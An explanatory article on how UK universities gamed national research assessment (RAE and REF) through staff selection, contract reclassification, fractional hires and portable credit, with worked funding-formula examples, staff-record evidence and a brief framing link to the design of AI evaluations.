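# How national research assessment regimes were gamed and adjusted, and what that implies for AI evaluation

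## How research assessment works and why it is gamed

In a national research assessment, a public body grades the research done by a country's universities. When the grades determine how much money each university receives, this is called performance-based research funding. The United Kingdom held the first such assessment in 1986, and other countries followed. *Building on Success and Learning from Experience* (Stern, 2016), a review for the British government, cites the OECD on a clear international trend towards this kind of funding. Some countries ask panels of academics to read and judge the work, while others compute a score from counts of publications or citations. Either way, universities know the rules in advance and their funding depends on the result, so they have learned to raise their scores in ways that do little for the research itself. Public bodies have repeatedly rewritten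 the rules in response. This forty-year record shows what happens to an evaluation when the people being evaluated have a stake in the score, a problem that designers of tests for AI systems now share.

The UK has held eight rounds and is preparing a ninth.

| Name | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Research Selectivity Exercise | 1986, 1989 |
| Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) | 1992, 1996, 2001, 2008 |
| Research Excellence Framework (REF) | 2014, 2021, 2029 |

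### What the British exercise is for

The UK began assessing university research to make its funding decisions more transparent. Jump (2013), in *Evolution of the REF*, interviewed the people who designed the successive rounds, starting with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. When Swinnerton-Dyer took over the University Grants Committee in 1983, it divided public money among universities, but nobody on it could give him an "intelligible" account of how it shared out the research part. As far as he could tell, the committee looked at last year's grant and adjusted it. Budgets were shrinking, and he thought universities would soon want proof that the cuts fell fairly. For each subject, his 1986 exercise asked universities for only five publications or patents and up to four pages of description. The committee enforced the page limit by pulping the last 48 pages of one department's 52-page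 submission.

The main purpose of research assessment is still to distribute money, but it has gained other uses. Stern lists several: evidence for national priorities, accountability for public spending, an incentive for universities and individual academics, a guide for universities' own budgeting, and a benchmark of reputation. A strong result also gives a university access to some doctoral training grants and helps it attract students. So a university can want a better grade even when it brings no extra research money.

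### What a university submits and how panels grade it

A team at Research England, the funding body for English universities, runs the REF for itself and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), universities submit their work by noon on 24 November 2028 in up to 34 units of assessment, which are subject areas such as history or physics. A submission has parts with fixed weights:

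- Research outputs, meaning publications and other products of research, carry 55% of the score.
- Impact case studies carry 25%. Each is a short narrative, with evidence, of an effect that research had outside universities.
- Written statements and data about strategy, people and the research environment carry the other 20%.

The size of the submission depends on the number of research staff, which the REF counts in full-time equivalents (FTE), so a half-time post counts as 0.5. According to REF 2029 (2025), a unit must submit 2.5 outputs per FTE, and each must have first appeared between 1 January 2021 and 31 December 2028.

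Each unit of assessment has its own sub-panel of experts, and four main panels keep the sub-panels consistent. The experts rate each piece of work from 1* to 4*. In REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions*, 4* means "world-leading in terms of originality, significance and rigour", 3* means internationally excellent but short of that, 2* means recognised internationally, and 1* means recognised nationally. The differences between the levels are small. In Aberystwyth University's *REF Research Output Quality Criteria*, the originality criteria for 4* and 3* differ mainly in whether the work is "outstandingly" or "significantly" novel.

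The published result is a quality profile, which gives the percentage of the submission at each level. It will appear in December 2029, and universities cannot appeal against it.

### From grades to money

The funding bodies use the results to distribute an estimated £2 billion a year (REF 2029, 2026). This quality-related (QR) funding is an annual block grant that universities can spend on their own research priorities. Not all of it depends directly on the grades. For England in 2026–27, Research England (2026) has budgeted £2,024 million of QR funding, of which £1,327 million is "mainstream" QR, distributed by a formula based on REF results. The rest goes to separate funds for doctoral supervision, research with charities and businesses, and national research libraries.

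The formula comes from UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* (UKRI, or UK Research and Innovation, is Research England's parent body). In general form, a university earns in each subject a weighted volume

M = V × Q × C

where V is staff volume in FTE, Q is a quality weight and C is a subject cost weight, higher for laboratory sciences than for history. Q summarises the quality profile:

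Q = w₄p₄ + w₃p₃

Here p₄ and p₃ are the shares of work at 4* and 3*, and w₄ and w₃ are the prices that the funder puts on those levels. Work at 2* and below earns nothing. England also applies a small extra weight for London universities, and runs the sum separately for outputs, impact and environment. A university then receives

grant = B × M ÷ (the sum of M over all universities)

where B is a fixed pot. Because the pot is fixed, one university's gain is always a loss to the others.

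Two invented universities, Alder and Birch, share £1 million for outputs in one subject with a cost weight of 1. The funding weights w₄ = 4 and w₃ = 1 are the ones now in force in England. Every other number is made up.

| | V | 4* | 3* | Q | M | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 30% | 50% | 1.7 | 68 | £485,714 |
| Birch | 60 | 20% | 40% | 1.2 | 72 | £514,286 |

### The levers

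Alder's managers can start by changing whose work is counted. Suppose they hire one professor from Birch whose work is all rated 4*, and the rules let that work move with the professor (portability). Alder now has 41 staff and M = 72, while Birch has 59 staff and M = 68. Alder and Birch have swapped grants, which moves about £28,600 from Birch to Alder even though nobody has done any new research.

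They could also leave people out. Suppose eight of Alder's forty staff produce only work below 3*, and the rules allow Alder not to submit them. V falls to 32, the 4* share rises to 37.5% and the 3* share to 62.5%, so Q rises from 1.7 to 2.125. Alder gains no money, because 32 × 2.125 is still 68. V × p₄ is the amount of 4* work, which doesn't change when Alder leaves out work that earns no funding. But its profile looks much better, which matters for reputation. Before 2008, leaving people out could also affect funding, because each department received a single grade that set the rate for everyone it submitted. A department just below a grade boundary could raise the rate for all its remaining staff by dropping a few people. A department safely above the boundary could, as a former official told Jump, "hide a very long tail" of weaker work and collect the top rate for that too.

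Universities can also gain by choosing which outputs to submit. With 40 FTE, Alder must submit 100 outputs, so each is worth one percentage point of the profile. Swapping a 3* paper for a 4* paper raises M to 69.2 and the grant by about £4,400 a year until the next results take effect. If both papers already exist, the whole gain comes from correctly guessing which one the panel will rate higher. Universities therefore run mock assessments and pay consultants to read their papers beforehand.

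The same £4,400 also depends on timing. If the 4* paper comes out in January 2029 instead of December 2028, it misses the round and doesn't earn the money. An academic who knows this has a reason to publish in December, even if the paper isn't ready.

How a university describes its work matters most in the case studies and environment statements, where the panel judges the university's own account. Together these make up 45% of the 2029 score. Swinnerton-Dyer had wanted to assess departments' links with industry, but he called the assessment of impact "a licence for lying" because he thought the evidence was "uncheckable".

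All of these levers depend on universities knowing the rules. Bahram Bekhradnia, who designed the 1992 round, told Jump that in an ideal exercise people would wake up to find a score and have no idea how they got it. The courts made that impossible. The Institute of Dental Surgery sued over its 1992 result and lost, but the judge warned that experts could no longer simply say that they had used their judgement, and panels in later rounds had to set out their criteria and working methods more explicitly. Large sums of money invite such challenges, which force the rules to be explicit, and Bekhradnia thinks explicit rules promote "gamesmanship". But he doubts that the games change the results in more than a few marginal cases, and objects mainly to the waste. The formula gives this some support, because if Alder and Birch both pay to polish their submissions and do it equally well, their shares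 stay roughly the same despite the expense.

### Peer review and bibliometrics

The REF rests on peer review, in which subject experts read and judge the work. A bibliometric system instead computes an indicator from publication records, such as the number of papers, points for the standing of the journals, or citations. The calculation is cheap and produces the same result each time. Peer review is slow, and Stern concedes that panels short of time struggle to stay consistent. But academics and universities who gave evidence to Stern argued that, outside a few sub-disciplines, metrics capture only some dimensions of quality.

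The two methods are also gamed in different ways. Where a country pays by the paper, researchers can work out what a paper will earn before writing it, and can split one study into two papers and be almost certain of doubling the reward. Swinnerton-Dyer anticipated this in 1986. He declined to ask departments how much they published in total, because the question would "only encourage the production of low-quality papers".

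A university assessed by a panel cannot be as certain of its grade, so it works on whatever the rules count. Peer-review exercises still count many things, including full-time-equivalent staff, the outputs required, publication dates, and the case studies required for a given number of staff. Much of the gaming that Stern heard about involved these counts. Universities hired people just before the deadline, and submitted fewer staff to avoid having to provide another case study. Expert judgement may protect a paper's grade, but the formula multiplies that grade by a headcount, which the experts do not assess.

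### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two generalisations from the 1970s, neither of them about universities, describe what tends to happen next.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that such a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The usual source for the line is now Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the same wording as the original. In a first-person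 account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a humorous "throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

In that account, the authorities who set a target also want to show success, so they may hold back when they see the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. Later versions usually omit this point. A funding body that needs evidence that its money improves research has the same temptation.

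The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written about higher education. It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the spread of audit in British universities.

Campbell's law is broader. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist writing in the mid-1970s about the evaluation of social programmes, proposed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". His clearest case was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to gains in test scores. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to items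 on the final test. Campbell thought such tests were useful under normal teaching, but that once the score became the goal, the test stopped measuring what children knew and the teaching got worse.

Applied to research, Goodhart's remark predicts that the share of work rated 4* will become less informative as it rises. Campbell's predicts that the research itself will change too, for instance because academics choose safe topics that yield papers before the deadline. Stern found this worry both in the literature and among the people who gave evidence, but admitted that firm proof is hard to come by. Campbell likewise called his own examples mostly anecdotal. Both laws give reason to expect gaming, but neither predicts how much there will be or how quickly it will appear, so the effect of a given rule has to be measured.

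### Gaming, strategy and fraud

A response to the rules is gaming, whatever its motive, if it raises a score without a matching rise in what the score's designers want to measure. If a university gives its best chemists a new laboratory and fewer lectures purely for the sake of the REF, and the chemistry gets better, the exercise has worked as intended. The Stern review accepts that universities "will and should have strategies" for their research. It objects to tactics that lift REF results at the expense of good research and staff development over the longer term.

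Fraud involves a false statement, such as listing an employee who does not exist or inventing the evidence in a case study. Auditors can catch false statements, and the funding councils have audited submissions for accuracy since at least 1992. They cannot catch gaming in the same way, because every entry in a gamed submission may be true, so the funder's main remedy is to change the rule.

When a university puts a researcher based abroad on a small fractional contract, and that person does next to nothing there except appear in the submission, the university's score rises but its research does not improve. Alder's new professor is harder to classify, because research at Alder really is better after the move, though research in the country as a whole is not. Rama Thirunamachandran, who oversaw the 2008 round at the English funding council, told Jump that the full transfer of credit was justified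 because the results set funding for the following six years, so the money should go where the researcher now works. That argument treats the grade as a measure of what a university can do next. If the grade is instead a reward for research already done, Alder is being rewarded for work that Birch paid for. In 2001 the funding bodies let a department that had lost a researcher share the credit, but they withdrew this concession in 2008.

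## Choosing which staff are counted

From 1992 until 2014, British universities chose which of their academics to submit for assessment. Panels read work only by those academics, and the funding formula counted only them. A department could therefore raise its average grade by leaving out its weaker researchers, but doing so also lowered the headcount by which the funder multiplied the grade.

### The trade between average and volume

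Up to 2001, when one grade set the rate for a whole department, leaving people out paid only up to a point. Suppose a department of 20 falls just short of a grade boundary. Below the boundary the rate is 2 units a head and above it 3 (both rates are invented), so submitting everyone earns 40 units. If dropping four people lifts the department over the boundary, the other 16 earn 48. If it has to drop eight, the remaining 12 earn only 36, and it would have done better to keep everyone. Leaving out a fraction d of the staff pays when

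(1 − d) × r₂ > r₁

where r₁ is the rate below the boundary and r₂ the rate above it. With these rates, a department gains as long as it drops less than a third of its staff.

In 2008 the quality profile removed the boundary but kept the trade-off. In another invented department of 20, ten people produce only 4* work, six only 3* and four only 2*. The funding weights are again 4 and 1.

| Submission | Staff | Average stars | Funding units |
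|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 3.30 | 46 |
| Only those with 3* or 4* work | 16 | 3.63 | 46 |
| Only those with 4* work | 10 | 4.00 | 40 |

As at Alder, leaving out the four people with 2* work costs nothing and raises the average, which newspapers use to rank departments. Leaving out the six with 3* work as well raises the average to a perfect score and costs only 13% of the grant, because each of them brings in a quarter as much as a person with 4* work. A university that mainly wants money therefore submits 16 people, while one that mainly wants a place in the rankings may submit only ten.

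### Selection in 2014

For REF 2014, a university normally had to provide four outputs for each person it submitted. According to *Building on Success and Learning from Experience*, the 2016 review by the economist Nicholas Stern, panels assessed the work of about 50,000 academics, out of a possible population of up to 145,000. The English funding council found that universities had selected 67% of eligible men and 51% of eligible women. Selection rates were also lower for Black and Asian staff and for people who had declared a disability.

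These figures use different denominators. Fifty thousand out of 145,000 is about a third, well below the selection rate for either sex, so the funding council must have used a narrower pool. How many researchers the universities left out depends on who counts as a researcher. This definition mattered much more once the rules required universities to submit all of them.

Part of the gap between men and women could have arisen even if the selection meetings were unbiased. Someone who had worked part-time, raised a child or spent years in industry was less likely to have four good papers. The rules let such people submit fewer without penalty, and 29.2% of the staff in the 2014 submissions used this allowance or a similar one, up from 12.2% in 2008. But they had to document their circumstances, which some respondents told Stern was distressing. The selection rates don't show how much of the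 gap came from the four-output rule and how much from managers' judgements about whose work would score well.

Stern heard that being left out also carried a stigma and could damage a person's career for years. Yet some universities left people out, whatever the quality of their work, only to avoid having to submit another case study.

### The Stern review

Jo Johnson, the minister for universities and science, commissioned the review in November 2015, after the cost of the exercise had risen sharply. Stern worked with a steering group of senior academics and published the review in July 2016. The team received more than 300 responses to a call for evidence and held 40 interviews with universities, academics and users of research. The consultancy Technopolis reviewed the literature and compared other countries' systems.

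The call for evidence included a question about how institutions had "gamed" the REF. Respondents described highly selective submissions that did not represent a department's research, as well as late hiring, token contracts for researchers based abroad and the avoidance of extra case studies.

This is testimony, much of it from institutions that competed with one another. It establishes that the practices existed and that people in the system recognised them, but the review does not estimate how many universities used each tactic or how much money it redirected. The selection rates are firmer evidence because they come from the submissions themselves.

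Most respondents did not want a different system. Stern agreed, judging that the exercise had helped to raise the quality of British research and that a complete redesign would add work and uncertainty. The review set out principles and left the formulae to the funding bodies. It recommended that universities submit every member of staff who was active in research.

Panels had read about 190,000 outputs in 2014, and Stern did not want them to read many more, but at four outputs each, 145,000 people would have supplied 580,000. The review therefore proposed that each unit submit an average of about two outputs per FTE, so one person might supply six and a colleague none. Stern accepted that even two might be too many, and 190,000 outputs spread over 145,000 people is only 1.3 each. The flexible average also meant that a thin publication record would no longer be a reason to exclude anyone.

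Other recommendations were that outputs should stay with the university where the author worked when a publisher accepted them, and that panels should keep using peer review, with citation data to help them. Universities should also have more freedom in choosing which case studies to submit, and should describe the research environment of the whole institution as well as of each unit.

### The rules for REF 2021

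The funding bodies accepted the principle of submitting everyone, but applied it only to staff with "significant responsibility for research". These are people who are expected to do independent research as part of their job and are given explicit time and resources for it. A university had to return all such staff whom it employed on the census date, 31 July 2020. Each unit submitted 2.5 outputs per FTE and, as EdCentral notes, every individual had to supply at least one and no more than five.

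The funding bodies did not adopt Stern's suggestion that some researchers might submit nothing. With a minimum of one piece of work each, a panel would see something by every researcher, and a university could not hide one person's weak work entirely behind a colleague's strong work.

The rule brought many more people into the exercise, with academic participation rising by 46%, according to Times Higher Education's *Some UK universities saw teaching contract jump as REF loomed* (2021). Times Higher Education's *Teaching-only contracts up again as REF approaches* (2020) had reported an expected increase of 22,500 FTE, based on a survey of universities' intentions before the deadline.

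But a university could still gain by counting fewer researchers. For example, a unit of 20 FTE might submit its required 50 outputs, of which 20 are 4*, 22 are 3* and eight are 2*. If two people are no longer counted, the unit needs only 45 outputs and can drop five of the 2* papers. Its average rises from 3.24 to 3.38 stars and its grant stays the same. In 2014 the university could have excluded those two people by leaving their names off a list, but in 2021 it had to change what their contracts required of them.

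### Moves to teaching-only contracts

British universities report their staff each year to the Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA), which classifies academic contracts as teaching-only, research-only, or teaching and research. Staff on teaching-only contracts did not have to enter the REF. Their share of academics rose from 26% in 2015–16 to 35% in 2021–22, according to HESA's *Higher Education Staff Statistics*.

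Some universities reclassified staff abruptly. At the University of Suffolk, managers moved about 100 people, roughly two-thirds of the full-time academics, to teaching-only status in the year before the census date. The university confirmed to Times Higher Education that this was related to the REF. At the University of Northampton, the share of academics on teaching and research contracts fell from 96% in 2018–19 to 30% a year later, while the teaching-only share rose from 2% to 67%. A spokesman attributed this to a university-wide review of contracts, part of a strategy to reward "different, but equally valuable, contributions".

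Other universities gave explanations that had less to do with research assessment. Staffordshire University, where four out of five full-time academics had become teaching-only, said it had reviewed career pathways after a staff survey. Keele said its increase came from teaching fellows who had applied to become lecturers on an education and scholarship track. Newcastle denied any connection with the REF and said it had added teaching staff while its research and joint posts stayed stable.

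Only Suffolk admitted the motive, though the timing at Northampton suggests the same one. Even at these two universities, we can't tell from the numbers whether the change was gaming. If nearly all of Northampton's academics had research in their contracts but many of them did none, the new contracts corrected an error and gave the REF a more accurate count. But if the university took research out of the job descriptions of people who were doing it, it removed real research from the panel's view and may also have reduced the research itself. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, notes that people on teaching-only contracts may still do research but usually get no time or credit for it (Thornborough, Roblero and Cullen, in *Rise of teaching only contracts has reshaped the UK’s academic workforce*).

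In Times Higher Education's *Teaching-only contracts* (2021), Jo Grady, general secretary of the lecturers' union UCU, said that universities often used these contracts to force staff into different roles, and blamed "perverse incentives" in the submission rules. The article's headline said that 20,000 academics had "moved" to such terms in five years, but the figures do not show whether individuals moved. They show how many people held each kind of contract on one day each year, and HESA warns that its staff records cannot easily be linked between years. The number of teaching and research staff stayed just under 100,000 while teaching-only numbers rose, so most of the net increase must have come from extra posts, although new research appointments could have concealed some reclassification.

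### Student numbers as a rival explanation

Universities also needed more teachers. England lifted its cap on student numbers in 2015–16, just before Stern reported, so the start of the rise fits either explanation.

Thornborough and colleagues' figures cover the social sciences, humanities and arts. Teaching-only staff in those subjects increased by 49% between 2012–13 and 2024–25, from 31,500 to 46,890, while teaching and research staff increased by only 2%, from 52,655 to 53,910. The two groups combined grew by about 20%. Student numbers rose by 23% over a slightly shorter period, from 2015–16 to 2024–25. The total number of staff who teach therefore grew roughly in line with student numbers, as one would expect if student demand drove the hiring.

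The REF rules on staff were the same for every discipline, yet teaching-only numbers more than doubled in psychology and in business and management between 2012–13 and 2023–24, while in history they fell by 29% between 2012–13 and 2024–25. At the research-intensive universities of the Russell Group, teaching-only staff rose by 129%, but teaching and research staff also rose, by 36%. Relabelling researchers would not by itself have increased both groups. At the former polytechnics and other newer universities, teaching-only staff increased in most subjects while teaching and research staff declined. That looks more like reclassification, though course closures could also explain some of it.

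Student numbers do not explain the kind of contract that universities offered. Of the about 16,600 extra staff in Thornborough and colleagues' data, 92% were teaching-only. A university that needed another lecturer could hire one with time for research, who would count in the REF and increase the number of outputs it had to submit, or one on a teaching-only contract, who would teach more hours and not count. Cost and the REF both favoured the teaching-only contract for anyone unlikely to produce highly rated work.

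National numbers after the census date help separate the two causes. The counts below come from HESA's records, as reported by Times Higher Education and UCU.

| Academic year | Teaching-only staff | Share of academics |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | about 52,000 | 26% |
| 2019–20 | 72,520 | 32% |
| 2020–21 | 72,885 | 32% |
| 2021–22 | 80,835 | 35% |
| 2023–24 | 88,725 | 36% |
| 2024–25 | 85,170 | 35% |

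Growth in teaching-only posts slowed for only a year after the REF census date, which suggests that the REF was not the main cause. Sahin (2026), in *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*, calculates that these posts increased by 1% in 2020–21, during the pandemic, and then by 11% in 2021–22, the fastest growth of the decade, when no REF count was close. The first recorded fall came in 2024–25. In Times Higher Education's *Teaching-only and temporary roles bear brunt of UK jobs cull* (2026), Cornelia Lawson, an economist at the University of Manchester, explained that universities no longer needed the temporary teachers they had hired for the rise in student numbers after Covid.

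Teaching-only numbers grew by about 39% in the four years before the REF census and by 22% in the four years after it. HESA began to cover some additional institutions in 2019–20, but they had only about 1,600 academics in total, too few to account for the difference. Student demand probably produced most of the new teaching posts, and the REF probably sped up the change before 2020, most visibly at a few teaching-focused universities. No one knows how many people lost research from their contracts because of the REF. Even so, the all-staff rule brought in far more people than known reclassifications removed, so it mostly worked as a remedy for selection.

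### Counting contracts for REF 2029

For the next round, universities will no longer submit a list of staff. Research England (2024) told vice-chancellors that there would be no REF census and that the size of each submission would be based on contracts in the HESA staff record. The aim was to break the link between individuals and submissions and to remove the "perverse incentives" of a single census date. According to Dementia Researcher's *REF 2029 Guidance* (2026), which summarises the final rules of November 2026, the count is an average over two academic years, 2025–26 and 2026–27. Each unit must still submit 2.5 outputs per FTE.

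Because staff numbers are averaged over two years, late contract changes have little effect. Suppose a university moves a full-time researcher to a teaching-only contract on 1 July 2027. The researcher has already counted for 23 of the 24 months, so the average falls only from 1.0 to about 0.96. The same change a month before the 2020 census date removed the researcher from the count entirely. To get that effect now, a university must keep someone out of research for two years.

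Universities still decide who is a researcher. REF 2029 keeps the 2021 definitions of significant responsibility for research and research independence, and each university applies them through its own code of practice, which the funding bodies must approve. Under the University of Sussex's *volume measure flowchart*, for example, research-only staff on grade 6 and below do not count, while the university assesses those on grades 7 and 8 individually. From spring 2027, universities may also amend two entries in the first year's record (2025–26), which show whether a contract counts and its unit of assessment (REF 2029's *HESA amendment process to be made available for REF fields*).

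The larger change is that a unit may submit any output with a "substantive link" to the university. According to Dementia Researcher, an author who contributed significantly to the work must have held a job there in which research was explicitly expected, at 0.2 FTE or more, for at least 12 continuous months. The author must have held the job when the output first appeared or while the research was under way, which generally means the two years before publication, or five for books and other long work. The author's contract need not be one the university counts for volume.

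REF 2029 removed the requirement that each researcher supply at least one output, to avoid putting pressure on individuals, and kept five as a recommended maximum. A unit of 20 full-time researchers must submit 50 outputs, so ten people could supply them all. Under the 2021 rules, the panel would have seen at least one output from each of the 20. EdCentral warns of the risk that universities will rely on the few researchers they expect to do well.

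For a university with papers to spare, this reverses the old incentive. In 2014, leaving someone out of the assessment also removed them from the staff volume, but in 2029 a university can count a researcher even if no panel reads their work. Under the present funding formula, a researcher who publishes nothing adds one to the staff volume and 2.5 to the number of outputs required. If colleagues have enough unused 3* papers to cover those outputs, the grant goes up, so the university gains by counting more people as researchers. If only 2* papers are left, the grant stays the same and the average score falls, so the university still has a reason to move the researcher to a teaching-only contract.

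It will also be harder to see whose work is missing. Wonkhe, a higher education policy site, notes that inequalities in the number of outputs per person and in output scores persisted in 2021, even though everyone with significant responsibility for research was included. REF 2029 (2026) told its panels that it will not collect details of individual staff, so the funding bodies will not be able to use the submissions to compare men and women as they did in 2014. Instead, each university must show in its environment statement that its outputs represent the "diversity of research within the unit", so the university will be describing its own selection.

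## Hiring researchers before the census date

Universities could also improve a submission by hiring researchers shortly before the census date. In the 2008 and 2014 rounds, only the university that employed a researcher on that date could submit their papers, wherever the research had taken place. Someone who changed jobs on 30 October 2013, the day before the REF 2014 census date, brought along their best four papers of the past six years. The new employer got all the credit for those papers and several years of funding, even though the old employer had paid for most of the work.

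### One-day-a-week contracts

An academic needed a contract of at least 0.2 FTE, or one day a week, to count in REF 2014. A professor based abroad could hold such a contract without giving up a full-time post at home. These contracts were attractive to universities because a professor on 0.2 FTE added only 0.2 to the staff volume but could submit four papers, each of which affected the quality profile as much as a full-time colleague's paper did.

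In a hypothetical department, ten full-time staff submit 40 papers, all rated 3*. The managers can hire two professors with four 4* papers each, either full-time or for one day a week. The funding weights are again 4 for a 4* paper and 1 for a 3* paper.

| Submission | Staff volume | 4* papers | Quality weight | Funding units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing staff only | 10 | 0 of 40 | 1.0 | 10 |
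| With two 0.2 contracts | 10.4 | 8 of 48 | 1.5 | 15.6 |
| With two full-time hires | 12 | 8 of 48 | 1.5 | 18 |

The part-timers bring in 5.6 extra units and the full-timers 8, so by hiring part-timers the department gets 70% of the money for 20% of the salary. Its average grade rises from 3.00 to 3.17 stars in both cases.

Shortly before the 2013 census date, Jump (2013) used freedom-of-information requests to count these contracts for *Twenty per cent contracts rise in run-up to REF*. The 105 universities that answered in time had recruited 1,139 academics on 0.2 contracts since October 2011, up 63% from 699 in the previous two years. Half of the new contracts would end within a year of the census date. Cambridge had recruited 37 people, up from seven. Its spokesman told Times Higher Education that they included scholars nearing retirement or reducing their hours, but admitted that the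 REF had been "a consideration". Imperial College London refused to release its figures, saying that disclosure could affect its future research funding. Not every contract was related to the REF. The University of Hertfordshire, which recruited the most people (75), said they included seconded health professionals and visiting lecturers.

These appointments made up about 0.6% of the 180,000 academics then working in UK universities. Graeme Rosenberg, who managed the REF at the English funding council, was unconcerned because they were a "small fraction" of the academic workforce. But panels read work by only about 50,000 people in 2014, and a few part-timers could noticeably change one department's profile.

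### Sixteen years of staff records

The best evidence on hiring comes from Harris, Mate-Sanchez-Val and Ruiz Marín (2024), in *Institutional ‘gaming’ involving staff turnover during recent research evaluation exercises*. They used the individual staff records that 134 universities sent to HESA for every academic year from 2004/05 to 2019/20. Unique staff numbers let them identify who was new to UK universities ("starters"), who had come from another UK university ("movers") and who had left the system ("exits"). They focused on full professors at the 24 Russell Group universities, where turnover followed the assessment cycle most closely. In an average year, 2.4% of these professors were starters, 1.5% were movers and 5.2% left.

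A raw count of hires could rise for reasons unrelated to assessment, such as a change in the age of the workforce. Harris and colleagues therefore fitted a random-effects multinomial logit model, which estimates the probability that professor *i* belongs to group *m* in year *t*:

Pr(yᵢₜ = m) = exp(xᵢₜβₘ + uᵢₘ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xᵢₜβⱼ + uᵢⱼ)

Here x contains the year and the professor's recorded characteristics, including age, salary, hours, type of contract, subject and nationality. The β terms are the weights on these variables for each group, and u stands for lasting, unrecorded differences between individuals. The sum runs over the four groups (starters, movers, exits and those whose status did not change). The year effects show how far hiring departed from its 2008/09 level, after controlling for everything else in x.

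Hiring fell sharply after both of the earlier census dates. The probability of being a starter dropped by 4.8 percentage points between 2006/07 and 2008/09 and by 2.7 points between 2012/13 and 2014/15, both more than the average starter rate. The probability of being a mover fell by 0.7 points each time, about half its average. Exits rose by 2.3 and 1.8 points, as if professors had put off retirement until after the count.

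The 2014 cycle is clearer than the 2008 cycle because the records cover the whole rise and fall in its starter rate. For 2008, they start only three years before the census date, when the estimated rate was already at its highest. The next table uses the study's year effects for starters to compare the years before REF 2014 with those before REF 2021.

| Academic year before the count | REF 2014 | REF 2021 |
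|---|---|---|
| Fourth-last | +1.0 points | +0.7 points |
| Third-last | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Second-last | +2.9 | +0.8 |
| Last | +3.7 | +0.1 |

There was no build-up before REF 2021. Exits were half a point less likely in 2019/20 than in 2014/15, a much smaller change than in the earlier cycles.

The hiring cycle was much stronger among starters, many of whom came from abroad, than among movers between universities, although critics of the REF often described a transfer market in which rich universities poached staff from poorer ones. Starters worked 54% of full-time hours on average, compared with 93% for movers, and nearly a quarter of starters had fixed-term contracts. A small but noticeable group were 66 or older, especially before the 2008 and 2014 counts. About 60% of the professors who moved to a Russell Group university came from another one, so most of the poaching took place within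 that group.

### Whether the hires paid for themselves

For business and management departments, Harris and colleagues also compared the QR funding earned by a professor whose work was all rated 4* with the cost of employing that professor. They calculated the cost as the median salary of a new starter plus the employer's national insurance and pension contributions. In the more generous scenario, the new professor also helps one colleague improve from 3* to 4*.

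| Funding year | Extra QR a year | Extra QR if a colleague also improves | Annual cost of a starter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | £43,208 | £67,898 | £94,710 |
| 2016–17 | £43,264 | £67,290 | £132,300 |
| 2022–23 | £23,946 | £36,243 | £114,840 |

The funding covered 46% of the cost in 2009–10 but only 21% by 2022–23, and even in the generous scenario it covered less than a third. Harris and colleagues conclude that universities hired such people mainly for reputation and rankings.

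That conclusion holds for full-time professors hired only for the REF, but most professors also teach, supervise students and win grants, so QR does not have to cover the whole salary. One-day-a-week contracts weaken the conclusion further, because each costs about £18,900, a fifth of £94,710. A part-timer who brought in even half of the £43,208 would more than cover that cost, and in the invented department the share was 70%. Money may therefore explain some of the part-time hiring, though not the full-time hiring.

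Professors' pay shows little sign of a bidding war. *Professorial pay rises twice as fast as rest*, published seven months before the 2013 census date, raised the fear that the REF was inflating salaries. But full-time professors' average pay had risen by only 0.55%, or about £400, to £76,214, compared with a 0.2% rise for other academics.

### Rules that changed together

Several changes between 2014 and 2021 made a late hire less attractive, according to Harris and colleagues:

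- The old employer could now submit a departing researcher's papers as well as the new one.
- For anyone on a contract of 0.2 to 0.29 FTE, the university had to supply a statement with evidence of a real connection to the submitting unit. If it failed to show one, it would lose the papers.
- The weight of impact rose from 20% to 25%, and impact case studies stayed with the university where the research was done.
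- Universities had to submit all their researchers, with an average of 2.5 papers each instead of four. They could drop their weakest papers, so departments' averages moved closer together.
- Each 4* paper earned less, because panels gave that grade to many more of them.

The funding bodies applied all these changes to every university in the same round, so no group faced one without the others. Harris and colleagues think the new rules had the desired effect, but call for more research into why.

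Some of the changes are weaker explanations for a fall in hiring than they look. The old employer can now keep a departing researcher's papers, but the new employer can still submit them too, so its direct gain from the hire is the same. The hire is less attractive only because it no longer hurts a rival's results. The new output rule could also have encouraged hiring, because it let one star supply a larger share of a department's papers. In a department of ten, that share rose from four of 40 papers (10%) in 2014 to five of 25 (20%) in 2021. The lower funding for each 4* paper became known only after the results came out in 2022, so it could have discouraged hiring in 2018 only if universities had foreseen it.

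Uncertainty may also have mattered. In July 2016 the Stern review recommended ending portability, and the funding bodies did not publish their decisions until 2017. Until then, a university that hired someone for their past papers could not be sure it would be allowed to submit them.

The pandemic explains little of the change. It began during the last year in the table and may have helped push that year's figure down to 0.1. But the year before ended in July 2019, before the pandemic, and by the same stage of the previous cycle the starter effect had nearly tripled. Britain's vote to leave the European Union in June 2016 is harder to rule out as a cause. It may have deterred professors from abroad, who made up much of the earlier surge, and the model's year effects would not distinguish this from a response to the new rules.

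### What researchers believed

Researchers did not think that the gaming had stopped. *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers* (Manville, d'Angelo and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that Research England commissioned from the research institute RAND Europe and two universities, carried out between October 2020 and January 2021. Most of the 2,934 respondents to the national survey said that the REF had increased "game playing". Harris and colleagues report that half said it had done so greatly. The survey team also compared the opinions of 146 researchers at four universities with a survey from 2018 and found no change.

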